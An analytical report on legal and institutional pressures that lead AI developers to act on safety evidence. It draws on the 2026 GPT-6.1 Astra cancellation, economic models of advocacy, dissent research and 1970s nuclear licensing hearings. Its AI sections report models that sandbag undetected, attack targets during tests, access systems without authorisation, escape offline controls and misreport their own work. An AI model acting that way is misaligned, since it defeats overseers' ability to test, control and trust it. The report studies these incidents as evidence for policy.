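# How public hearings, adversarial review and disclosure duties affect whether AI developers act on safety evidence

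## How safety evidence reaches a developer's decision

Public hearings, adversarial reviews and disclosure duties are ways to make an organisation face evidence that its product may be dangerous. Governments have long used them for nuclear power, medicines, chemicals and tobacco. In 2025 and 2026 legislators began applying them to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies run most of the tests that could show their models are unsafe. They also lose sales and ground to rivals when they act on a bad result, which is a reason to doubt that the evidence alone will change what they do.

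*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes frontier models as the most capable of the foundation models, which take large amounts of data and computing power to train and can then serve many different applications. The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many users or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, through the products and services that other firms build on the model.

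Adverse safety evidence is a test result, incident, analysis or warning that suggests a system is more dangerous than its developer has assumed or claimed. Bommasani and colleagues argue that AI policy should draw on simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison as well as observed harm, because waiting for severe harm to occur would mean acting too late.

### The six steps

Evidence of a safety problem has to go through six steps to change a developer's decision: someone produces it, someone discloses it, critics test it, people examine it in public, the developer responds to it, and the developer acts on it. Someone can stop the process at each step.

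Producing safety evidence depends on the developer, which controls the model, the computers and the testers' time. It can decline to run a test or run an easy one, and it has ordinary reasons to do so, because testing delays a launch and a bad result leaves a record that a court may later ask for. The model's own behavior can now also make test results unreliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reported that in adversarial tests Astra could deliberately underperform without detection.

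Managers and lawyers can keep a finding inside the company because they fear liability or embarrassment, or because the investigation is unfinished. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own) gained unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal. The Australian prime minister made this public on 23 September, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). OpenAI said it had meant to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports. Employees can disclose what managers withhold, which is why Bommasani and colleagues count legal protection for whistleblowers among the key instruments of transparency.

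Critics need access to the model or the data, and the developer usually decides whether they get it. In September 2026 Anthropic chose not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model for pre-release testing by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests frontier models. Fladgate calls this a first for a major model. The British arrangement was voluntary, so the institute could not require Anthropic to submit the model.

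Legislators, regulators and judges decide whether to examine the evidence in public, and they may lack the expertise or the will to do so. A government that thinks the warnings are exaggerated, or fears that restrictions would help China, has little reason to hold an inquiry. Developers can also withhold details as trade secrets, or stay away if nobody can compel them to attend. The fifth step is the developer's answer, and failures there are harder to notice. If no rule sets a deadline, a company can ignore a finding or reply to a weaker version of it, and it may prefer to, because a written answer commits it to something. Finally, the company's executives and board, watched by investors and customers, decide whether to act, unless a public authority can order the company to.

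The legal instruments secure different steps in this process, and a country can have any one of them without the others. A hearing questions people in a formal setting, so it provides public examination and, to some extent, an answer. In a review, experts examine a safety claim, but they may work in private and may have no right to publish. A disclosure duty requires the company to tell a regulator or the public about risks, test results or incidents, but nobody has to test what it reports, and the company doesn't have to change anything. Only a power to intervene, such as the authority to stop a release, acts directly on the decision.

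### What counts as acting

A developer acts on evidence when it makes an observable change to what it trains, builds or releases; expressing concern is not enough. These changes range from small to large, and OpenAI made one of each within about four months of 2026.

The smallest change a developer can make in response to safety evidence is to fix one behaviour. OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra easier to "jailbreak", or trick past its safeguards, and adjusted the model's refusals of high-risk requests before releasing it in November. This is reported in the model's system card, the document of test results issued with a release, which is quoted at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi). Adding safeguards is a larger change. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI extended automatic monitoring for misaligned behaviour to every external use in which the model operates tools, which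 it said required significant computing power.

In August, OpenAI slowed work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the level in its risk framework at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems unaided. It also suspended internal projects that did not meet stricter security standards, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI To Slow Down Astra Model Release Over ‘Critical’ Cyber Capabilities*. OpenAI launched Astra in September, but Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that only a small group of trusted testers would get its strongest cyber capabilities.

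Cancelling a release and pausing training are stronger measures than these. On 20 September, an agent in training at OpenAI got past the controls meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run went on for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI had resumed after cutting the models off from the internet.

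The order is only a rough guide to cost. A brief pause in training may cost a company less than a long restriction on its best-selling product.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the model it had launched 25 days earlier. It had planned to put the new version into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The training incident of 20 September involved a different model.

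Internal tests had found that GPT-6.1 Astra went beyond what users had authorised, carrying on with tasks without asking permission and trying to use outside tools where that was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had and had not done. Helsinki Times' *OpenAI cancels new model release over safety concerns* reports that it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on both counts. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and described a trade-off. The model was less "lazy" than earlier ones, giving up less readily when a task became hard, but a model that persists in this way may also push past limits that people set on purpose. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* carries Jain's statement in some detail, but neither account gives rates, so an outside reader cannot tell how far the model fell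 short.

The safety of GPT-6 Astra, the standard of comparison, was itself in dispute. OpenAI had presented it as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, citing about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. On the day of the cancellation, the AISI published tests in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned cyberattacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) notes the institute's caveat that the model often appeared to recognise the simulation, and its reply that the model attacked targets it had described as real. The two sets of tests measured different things, and their results may both be right. Even so, "worse than GPT-6 Astra" meant worse than a model that customers were using and outside testers already found troubling.

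It is less clear who decided on the cancellation. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee of four directors, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, and company leaders brief it on safety tests before major releases. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments about the committee's powers. It can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it (Delaware News, 2025), and a memorandum published by the California Attorney General (2025) promises it an "effective approval right" over safety matters. Press accounts of the cancellation refer to OpenAI as a company and quote Jain, but do not describe any role the committee played. This matters because a veto by the committee would show a formal check at work, whereas a decision by safety staff and executives would show that the check was not needed this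 time. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who has campaigned over OpenAI's structure, doubts that the committee would use its power against a valuable product, citing the commercial pressure on its members, and argues that it needs its own staff.

The sources also disagree on what to call the event. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) describes it as a delay, while most others describe it as a cancellation. Each term partly fits, because OpenAI never released that version but kept the underlying base model for later ones. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to look for the root cause and then train the model further, rewarding the correct behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so for customers the cancellation meant waiting a few weeks for the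 next version.

The decision came at the end of a bad month for the company. During the summer, OpenAI models under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and further incidents came to light in September, including the Australian one. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on rogue agents for that week. The heads of several developers, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, had called for a slower pace.

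Much of the public attention went to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after about four months and warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", arguing that the leading companies were doing too little about it. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the warning when he called colleagues to a private briefing. RedState's *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026) reported that a communications firm with ties to the AI-safety movement was working with Coxon, but acknowledged that this did not prove the predictions wrong. The resignation provided an insider's judgement about the industry but no specific information about GPT-6.1 Astra.

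OpenAI was under commercial pressure to decide the other way. Anthropic launched a new model on the day of the announcement, OpenAI's annual developer conference was due the next day, and some users promised to switch.

### The problem of attribution

This sequence does not establish that public pressure stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have stopped the model simply because it failed its tests. On the public record, the company produced the evidence and acted on it more or less directly, and disclosure came afterwards. Whether pressure made a difference depends on whether OpenAI would have released the model if the same results had arrived when there was no such pressure.

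Observers readily infer causes from timing alone. According to Fladgate's summary, the influence ran the other way, and the cancellation prompted a White House meeting of AI executives on 29 September. But CBS News, reporting the cancellation, described that meeting as already arranged. Others suspected the cancellation was a publicity exercise. Jackson doubts this, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

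The decision and the announcement may have separate causes. A company might shelve a model only because of its test results, then announce the decision because caution is well received at the time. OpenAI later used the cancellation to its advantage when its policy executive Tom Duff Gordon told British MPs it was evidence that the company was "not racing to the bottom", as LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports. He also said that the model "didn't refuse enough", which is a different fault from the two that Jain had described in September.

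Timing is one of three kinds of evidence that would help separate the causes. OpenAI had already slowed GPT-6 Astra in August, before Coxon's resignation and the worst of the September headlines. By 3 September it also had what it called a "blocking" alignment evaluation, a test that a model must pass before staff can use it internally. Both facts suggest that test results could hold up a model before the pressure peaked. They are not conclusive, because some of the security incidents were known by August and the blocking test governed internal use, not public release. It would help more to know when the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra ran, when the safety staff made a recommendation and when the executives decided.

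Internal records would contain those dates and the release standard, which would be the most telling document. If OpenAI had written down the pass mark before September and the model missed it, the pressure was probably unnecessary. If someone raised the mark in the middle of the month, pressure becomes a more likely cause, though raising it could also have been a reasonable way to learn from the incidents. GPT-6.2 Astra offers a partial clue. Its system card, as quoted by thezvi, rates the model level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That weakness resembles one of the faults that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra. The fault may have been milder this time or outweighed by better results elsewhere, or OpenAI may have loosened its standard as attention moved on. Outsiders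 would need to see the thresholds to tell which explanation is right.

The remaining test is to compare OpenAI with a developer that had similar results but faced less scrutiny, and there is no clear example from September 2026. Anthropic released a model on the day OpenAI withheld one, but Anthropic was also under scrutiny, and nothing suggests that its model had failed comparable tests. Comparing two OpenAI models is somewhat more useful. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* reports that the company upgraded its cheaper Sol model to version 6.1 at the developer conference, so the same pressures in the same week did not stop every release. This favours an explanation specific to Astra, although a cheaper model may also have attracted less attention.

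Developers sometimes act on safety evidence without a public controversy like that of autumn 2026. In June 2025, OpenAI restricted access and widened outside review as its models approached a higher level of biological risk. Before the 2026 controversy, Anthropic had also withheld a Claude model because of its skill at finding software flaws. But those cases concerned what a model could help an attacker do, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra failed on its own conduct, and companies have less practice in deciding how much misconduct to tolerate.

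## Why opposing sides can uncover more than one investigator

When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, its own staff ran the tests and, as far as the public record goes, the company judged the results and made the decision. In court, by contrast, each side looks for evidence that helps its case, and a judge or jury decides after hearing both. Economists have modelled when opposing sides should uncover more evidence than a single investigator, and psychologists have tested parts of the idea in experiments. Both find advantages to having opposing sides, but under conditions that AI developers and their critics often don't meet.

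### What a judge can learn from silence

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies a decision maker who relies on people with a stake in the outcome for information. These people can withhold facts but can't fake them. This section calls the decision maker a "judge", but it could be a court, a regulator or a company board.

Suppose a developer has run a safety test that scores a model from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (safe), and it wants the judge to think well of the model. A trusting judge who hears nothing assumes an average score of 3, so a developer with a 1 or a 2 does better by keeping quiet. A sceptical judge realises that only low scorers would keep quiet. If the silent developers are those with a 1 or a 2, the judge infers an average of 1.5 from silence, and a developer with a 2 now gains by showing its score. Only developers with a 1 still have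 no reason to speak, so the judge can treat silence as a 1, and one self-interested party is enough to reveal the score, whatever it is.

This reasoning works only if the judge knows that the score exists, what range it could fall in and what the developer wants, and if the developer can easily prove its score. If the judge can't tell a developer that failed the test from one that never ran it, silence is no longer clear evidence of a bad result, and developers have a reason not to test.

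Rival parties can make up for a judge's lack of expertise. A judge who doesn't understand the test can't infer what is missing, but a critic who has the score and wants the model restricted will reveal a low one. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) summarise this result in *Sequential Advocacy* by saying that an unsophisticated judge learns only what someone presents, and that parties with conflicting interests make it more likely that someone will present the information.

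Competition alone does not guarantee that opposing sides will uncover more. Milgrom and Roberts found that it is generally not enough when the judge is unsophisticated or poorly informed, unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed or the judge is trying to serve the parties' interests. Two AI companies might compete fiercely for customers and still both prefer that a regulator not hear about a weakness their models share. For rivalry to make up for a judge's lack of expertise, the evidence has to be verifiable, and at least one party must have it and want the judge to see it.

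### What the evidence costs

The parties in Milgrom and Roberts's model already know the facts. Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) asks how to get people to look for facts when looking takes effort. In its model, as restated by Beniers and colleagues, a judge chooses between a change in one direction, a change in the opposite direction and the status quo. For an AI model already in limited use, these could be widening access, restricting it further and leaving it as it is. The judge makes a change if there is evidence for only one of the two changes. If there is evidence for both, or for neither, the status quo is best.

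Searching for evidence on one side costs K and succeeds with probability x, regardless of whether a search on the other side succeeds. The judge can recognise evidence but can't write an enforceable contract that pays for it, because a court couldn't check the quality of the evidence afterwards. The decision is easier to check, so the judge pays according to the decision.

Start with one investigator who is supposed to search both sides. Paying for the status quo would reward doing nothing, so the investigator receives w if the judge moves in either direction and nothing otherwise. After two searches the judge moves only if exactly one succeeds, which has probability 2x(1 − x). The investigator therefore expects to gain

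2x(1 − x)w − 2K

from searching both sides, and

xw − K

from searching only one. The investigator will do both searches only if the gain from two is at least as large as the gain from one, which rearranges to

w ≥ K / (x(1 − 2x)).

The investigator must also prefer two searches to none, but a smaller reward, K/(x(1 − x)), is enough for that.

Now give each side to a separate advocate, who is paid only if the judge moves that advocate's way. When both search, an advocate wins by finding evidence while the opponent finds none, which has probability x(1 − x). An advocate who doesn't search can't win. The reward therefore has to satisfy

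w ≥ K / (x(1 − x)).

If each search costs 1 (K = 1) and has a 40% chance of finding evidence (x = 0.4), the single investigator needs a reward of 12.5 and earns it 48% of the time. The judge therefore expects to pay 6 for two searches that cost 2 in total. With two advocates, each needs a reward of about 4.17 and wins it 24% of the time, so the judge expects to pay each of them 1, or 2 in total, which equals the cost of the searches.

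The difference arises because conflicting findings cancel the single investigator's reward. With one search, the investigator has a 40% chance of being paid. A second search adds 24 percentage points for cases in which only the second finds something, but removes 16 points for cases in which both succeed and the judge goes back to the status quo. The reward therefore has to be large enough to make a net gain of 8 points worth a whole search. An advocate doesn't face this problem, because an advocate's success can cancel only the opponent's reward.

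A safety team inside an AI company could face the same problem if its standing depended on changing launch decisions. If it found both a dangerous capability and a safeguard that contained it, the launch would go ahead as planned and the team would appear to have contributed nothing. An investigator whose first search succeeds before the second begins has even more reason to stop, because further searching can only put the reward at risk.

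The saving depends on how easy evidence is to find. At x = 0.1, the single investigator's expected pay is 2.25, against 2 for the advocates, so splitting the job saves little. As x approaches one half, the reward the investigator needs grows without limit, and above one half no payment of this kind will get one investigator to do both searches.

The model leaves out people who investigate from curiosity or professional duty, and many safety researchers would search for evidence on both sides on a flat salary. It also assumes that the judge cannot pay for the evidence itself. If the judge could pay K/x for each successful search, or 2.5 in the example, one investigator would do both searches for an expected total of 2. Software companies offer similar payments, called "bug bounties", to outsiders for each flaw they can demonstrate. Partisans may still be cheaper. *Partisan Advocates* (Kim,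 2014) extends the theory to contracts that pay for information and finds that agents who favour one outcome cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially when each argues for one side.

Beniers and colleagues also examined timing by dividing the search into two periods. If one side finds evidence in the first period, the other can at best restore the status quo, so an advocate paid only for winning would give up. To keep both searching, the judge must also pay advocates when the status quo is kept, which sometimes means paying advocates who have found nothing. If a search costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.4 in the first period and one third in the second, each advocate receives 1.4 more than the expected cost of searching under their formula.

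Their remedy is for the sides to take turns, as governments do when a spending ministry argues for a budget and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. The judge can then pay the second advocate according to what the first found. An AI developer could similarly publish its safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and a critic could then earn a reward for refuting it. Taking turns either delays the decision or leaves each side less time to search.

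Adding more parties does not always help either. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when parties lose something by disclosing verifiable facts, each may disclose less because others are disclosing, and adding a party can leave the judge worse off. Research groups that each face legal risk from publishing might therefore all wait for someone else to go first. When parties lose something by hiding facts, they can instead encourage one another to reveal more.

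### Law students who had to buy their facts

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) tested whether partisan lawyers find more evidence in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*. They asked 104 first-year law students to act as attorneys in an invented criminal case. Zemp had knocked his friend Adams to the floor in a tavern, and Adams had stabbed him with a piece of glass. The only issue was whether Adams had used too much force in self-defence.

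Each student had five chances to buy facts from the experimenter, and each extra fact cost more points than the one before, to imitate the growing effort of a real investigation. The students chose which facts to pass on to the judge. Half the students were partisans, whose pay depended partly on a favourable verdict. The rest were neutral and were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The researchers told each student whether the opposing attorney was partisan or neutral, and fixed the share of facts that favoured the student's side at 25%, 50% or 75%.

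Partisan students searched harder than neutral students only when most of the facts were against them, buying about 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for neutral students. When half or more of the facts favoured the partisans, the researchers found no significant difference between the numbers the two groups bought. Lind and colleagues' explanation is that a neutral lawyer can stop once the facts seem clear, but a partisan with a weak case has to keep looking for something to use.

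Partisan students were far more selective than neutral students in the facts they presented. On an index of slant, 0 means a student passed on the same mix of facts they had found, and 1 means the greatest possible slant. Neutral students averaged between 0.01 and 0.15, and partisans between 0.81 and 0.97. Partisans slanted slightly less when they faced another partisan. The researchers suspected that highly motivated students had misread some damaging facts as helpful and passed them on by mistake.

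Lind and colleagues then combined the students into pairs to see what a judge would have received from both attorneys together.

| Attorneys | Share of facts found for each side | Share presented to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutral | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two neutral | 25–75 | about 25–75 |
| One partisan (first figure), one neutral | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| One partisan (first figure), one neutral | 25–75 | about 33–67 |
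| One partisan (first figure), one neutral | 75–25 | 88–12 |
| Two partisans | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two partisans | 25–75 | about 36–64 |

Two partisans cancelled out each other's slant when the evidence was balanced. When the evidence favoured one side, they made the weaker case look stronger than it was, because the disadvantaged partisan had searched harder. The number of different facts reaching the judge did not reliably change, staying between about 18 and 20 for every type of pair. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the usual one that adversary procedure brings out more of the facts.

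Whether the distortion does harm depends on how well the first investigation represented the truth. Lind and colleagues point out that early evidence may be lopsided by chance, and then extra effort on the weaker side corrects it. If the evidence is lopsided because one side is right, the same effort hides the strength of that side's case. An adversarial hearing about AI might make a dangerous model look more defensible than it is, or make a safe one look more doubtful.

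AI oversight often most resembles the mixed pairs. A developer that wants to release its model argues for it, while a government institute or an academic group tries to report fairly. In the experiment, this arrangement moved the evidence toward the partisan's client by about ten percentage points, whatever the starting balance. The fair-minded investigator passed on facts for both sides, and nobody made a special effort to find facts against the partisan's client.

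Dewatripont and Tirole's model doesn't produce this kind of selection, because its advocates search only for facts that help them. As Beniers and colleagues observe of their own version, nobody then has anything to hide. Lind's students bought facts from a pool that contained both helpful and damaging ones, so they came across some of each. AI developers are in the students' position, because they don't know when they start a safety test whether it will come out well or badly.

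### Assigned and sincere dissent

An organisation that wants opposition without hiring two sides can appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the preferred plan. Many AI developers use something similar called a red team, a group assigned to attack a system or plan to expose its weaknesses. A red team usually runs tests as well as making arguments.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not, according to a summary by De Dreu and Weingart (2003). In a later review, *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (2019), Fjermestad counted 52 studies of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, a related method in which the critic also offers a rival plan. The experiments favoured devil's advocacy, but the case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry.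 Fjermestad notes that the experiments mostly used students and left out leadership, whereas the field studies followed practising managers. It is therefore uncertain how far the experimental advantage would carry over to a company whose chief executive wants to launch.

Most of these comparisons test whether an appointed critic is better than another way of reaching a decision, such as expert advice or consensus. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether an appointed critic is as good as a person who really disagrees. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), Nemeth describes two experiments in which people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and communicated through computers. This let the researchers keep the dissenter's arguments identical and change only what the group knew about the dissenter.

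In the first, participants had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case. They chose from eight $75,000 ranges, and every participant initially favoured less than $150,000. Some then met a dissenter who argued for a much higher sum, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Participants who faced sincere dissent afterwards listed more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending the position they already held.

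The second experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), had groups discuss a management problem for eight rounds with an accomplice who typed scripted comments. It compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned argument and one known to believe it. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Those who had faced sincere dissent produced more solutions and more creative ones. The three kinds of devil's advocate gave much the same results, so even a critic known to believe the argument lost the advantage of sincere dissent once the experimenter had assigned the role.

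Nemeth's explanation is that a sincere dissenter shows courage and conviction, and that listeners treat a role-player differently because they can't change the role-player's mind. The finding is compatible with Schwenk's, since an appointed critic can be better than none and still worse than a sincere one. But it is less direct evidence about decisions, because Nemeth and colleagues measured the number and quality of ideas, whereas an AI company needs to know whether a particular model is too dangerous to release.

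Assigned and sincere dissent may work best together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) examined escalation, the tendency to keep investing in a losing course of action. The researchers formed groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed at the start about how to divide money between two options, and they gave some groups a devil's advocate. Escalation fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. For a developer that has already spent heavily on training a model, this suggests giving the formal job of criticism to a team that includes people who actually doubt the plan.

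Hired advocates can still be useful, because a hard fact is true whether or not the person who found it is sincere. If a red team can make a model break into a protected system, executives can watch it happen. Sincerity matters more when people disagree about a judgement, such as whether a failure that was rare in tests is likely to happen in use.

### Unequal access, money and proof

The two economic models and the law-student experiment give both sides comparable access to the evidence. Lind's students bought evidence from the same pool at the same prices, and Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates have the same chance of success in their search. An AI developer, by contrast, holds the model, the training records and the logs of what the model did in use. An outside critic may have only the public version and no access to earlier test results.

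Suppose evidence for wider access and evidence for restriction are equally likely to exist, but the developer's search succeeds 40% of the time and the critic's only 10%. Even if the developer hides and invents nothing, the judge sides with it in 36% of cases (0.4 × 0.9) and with the critic in 6% (0.1 × 0.6), a sixfold difference. If the critic's search also succeeded 40% of the time, each side would win 24% of cases.

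Poor access can also stop critics from searching at all. Suppose winning is worth 5 to a critic, in money or reputation, and a search costs 1. If the developer's chance of success stays at 40%, the critic needs at least a one-in-three chance of finding evidence for a search to be worthwhile. Below that, a critic who follows these incentives won't search, and the judge hears only from the developer. A sceptical judge could correct for this by treating missing logs as a bad sign, but only if the judge knew which logs exist. A rule listing the tests and records a developer must keep would help the judge spot gaps.

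Critics also have less money than developers, and it isn't obvious who should pay them. In a lawsuit, each party has a stake large enough to justify hiring lawyers. The benefit of stopping a dangerous model is spread over the public, so no individual has much reason to fund the search for faults. Governments and charities can fund it, but a fixed grant doesn't reward finding anything, and paying critics only when they win would give them a reason to exaggerate minor faults. Researchers who depend on a developer for access or contracts also have a reason to stay on good terms with it, which weakens the opposing interests that the theory relies on.

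The hardest assumption to satisfy is that outsiders can verify what a developer discloses. A test result depends on the exact version of the model, the instructions it received, the tools it could use and the number of attempts. An outsider who sees only a score can't check these, or know how many less favourable runs the developer left out. Treating silence as a sign of bad results doesn't help here, because the developer has disclosed a score.

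Evidence of danger is often easier to verify than evidence of safety. A critic who finds a way around a model's safeguards can give the judge the method for someone else to try, but a developer can't demonstrate in the same way that no such method exists. Even a complete and honest set of logs may not show that a model is safe if it can underperform on purpose or recognise a simulation, as GPT-6 Astra apparently could. Letting outside reviewers run their own tests on the developer's systems would solve some of these problems, but the reviewers still wouldn't learn how a model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test.

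The economic models also assume that the judge will follow the evidence. A critic has less reason to search if nobody has to act on the result. In the earlier example, an advocate needed a reward of about 4.17. If the judge acted on the critic's evidence only half the time, the critic would need twice that reward.

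## Hearings with cross-examination and a binding decision

Some hearings, unlike most held by legislators, end in a decision such as a licence, a ban or a safety rule, which gives critics a reason to look for evidence. Two American disputes of the 1970s, over reactor cooling and genetic research, tested hearings that end in a decision on questions that few people outside the laboratories understood.

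### How such a hearing works

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated nuclear power until 1975, held licensing hearings that resembled trials. In 1971 it gave the public thirty days to ask for a hearing on the Pilgrim reactor in Plymouth, Massachusetts. Anyone who wanted to oppose a licence had to become an "intervenor", a full party to proceedings that could last for months, according to the book chapter *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*. The chapter was written soon after the events and is sympathetic to the AEC's critics.

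A licensing board then decided which objections to hear. According to a 1974 court opinion published by Justia, opponents raised 31 objections against Pilgrim. The board rejected 17 for reasons such as irrelevance or vagueness, and the opponents dropped three. The board accepted one for a hearing and put the other ten aside because they challenged the AEC's own rules. A critic could therefore be admitted to the proceedings and still have no chance to argue the main point.

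Parties to these local hearings could use subpoenas to legally compel companies and officials to produce documents and witnesses. Witnesses put their testimony in writing, and the other parties then questioned them about it in person. This cross-examination is useful because the author of a written statement can omit things. A questioner can ask who wrote a passage, what data support it and whether colleagues agree, and can follow an evasive answer with a narrower question. The transcript, written testimony and exhibits form the record.

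If the authority must base its decision on the record, it can't rely on a private assurance that nobody had a chance to challenge. It also has to explain how it got from the evidence to the decision, and a court can check the explanation. But the rule does not make the authority impartial or supply evidence that the parties failed to find.

### The emergency cooling hearings

Water carries heat away from a reactor's core. If a pipe breaks and the water escapes, the nuclear chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay still produces enough heat to melt the fuel. An emergency cooling system must flood the core again within a minute or so. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) relied mainly on computer calculations to judge whether these systems would work.

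In November and December 1970, engineers at the AEC's testing station in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model of a reactor. Escaping steam swept the emergency water out through the broken pipe, which the computer programs had not predicted. The model was too crude to prove that a real system would fail, but the result cast doubt on the programs. The AEC was responsible for promoting nuclear power as well as regulating it, and a long delay would have left new plants idle. In June 1971, the AEC issued "interim criteria" that allowed licensing to continue.

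The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), attacked the criteria. Its leading figures on reactors were Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist, and Daniel Ford, an economist in his twenties. Neither was a reactor engineer, but when they visited Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where the AEC did much of its safety research, they found the scientists there shared many of their doubts. Opponents were also raising the issue in hearings on individual reactors, so the AEC announced a single national hearing to settle it for all reactors.

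The AEC first proposed that this hearing be advisory. After negotiations with lawyers for the critics, it agreed to decide the issue on the record and to allow cross-examination, but it refused to let the critics subpoena documents or witnesses. Ford and Kendall (1974) point out that the three members of the hearing board were AEC employees. The final decision belonged to the AEC's commissioners, who had issued the interim criteria.

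The hearing opened on 27 January 1972. The AEC's regulatory staff, four reactor manufacturers, a group of electricity companies and the Consolidated National Intervenors took part. The Intervenors were a coalition of about 60 organisations and individuals, and Ford and Kendall provided their technical case. The sessions took 125 days and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript, according to the AEC's January 1974 Federal Register notice. *The Nuclear Power Debate, 1963–1975*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's official history, gives 135 days.

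Without subpoenas, the critics had to get documents in other ways. After they threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, the AEC released most of the internal memos they wanted. But it withheld the formal review of the criteria by its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts. Employees sent other papers in unmarked envelopes, and an AEC lawyer accidentally handed Ford a list of advice for witnesses that included "Never disagree with established policy."

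### What the AEC's own experts said

The memos gave the critics material for cross-examination. On 1 June 1971, weeks before the AEC issued its criteria, AEC specialists Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar had warned that the computer programs were too uncertain to provide a clear basis for licensing. Both later testified. Colmar called the criteria "a triumph of hope over reason", and Rosen said the AEC was disregarding what was probably a majority of the knowledgeable people available to its regulatory staff.

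Myron Cherry, the critics' lawyer, asked whether any member of the task force that had written the criteria could not personally support its testimony. Norman Lauben raised his hand and explained that an approved cooling system might fail to prevent a meltdown if one variable in the calculations were 20% lower. Other witnesses put a difference of that size within the uncertainty of measurement. The head of the task force, Stephen Hanauer, disagreed with Lauben. Cherry then asked which of the two men understood that area better, and Hanauer answered that Lauben did.

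The Oak Ridge metallurgist P. L. Rittenhouse had submitted bland written testimony, but under questioning sharply criticised the criteria and said that many colleagues had similar concerns. When asked to support this, Rittenhouse read out 28 names. One was William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge and had written to the AEC that the laboratory was not certain the criteria would provide reasonable assurance of safety. A superior had tried to get the letter back by calling it a draft, but Cottrell testified that it was not one.

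Curtis Haire, who managed safety research in Idaho for an AEC contractor, testified that the laboratory had been forced to remove almost all discussion of what the failed tests implied for real reactors. Milton Shaw, the AEC official in charge of reactor development, accepted the word "censoring" in a limited sense and said that reports should contain facts, not speculation. Shaw also claimed to be the sole author of written testimony defending the criteria. When Ford asked which documents he had consulted, Shaw could not name any.

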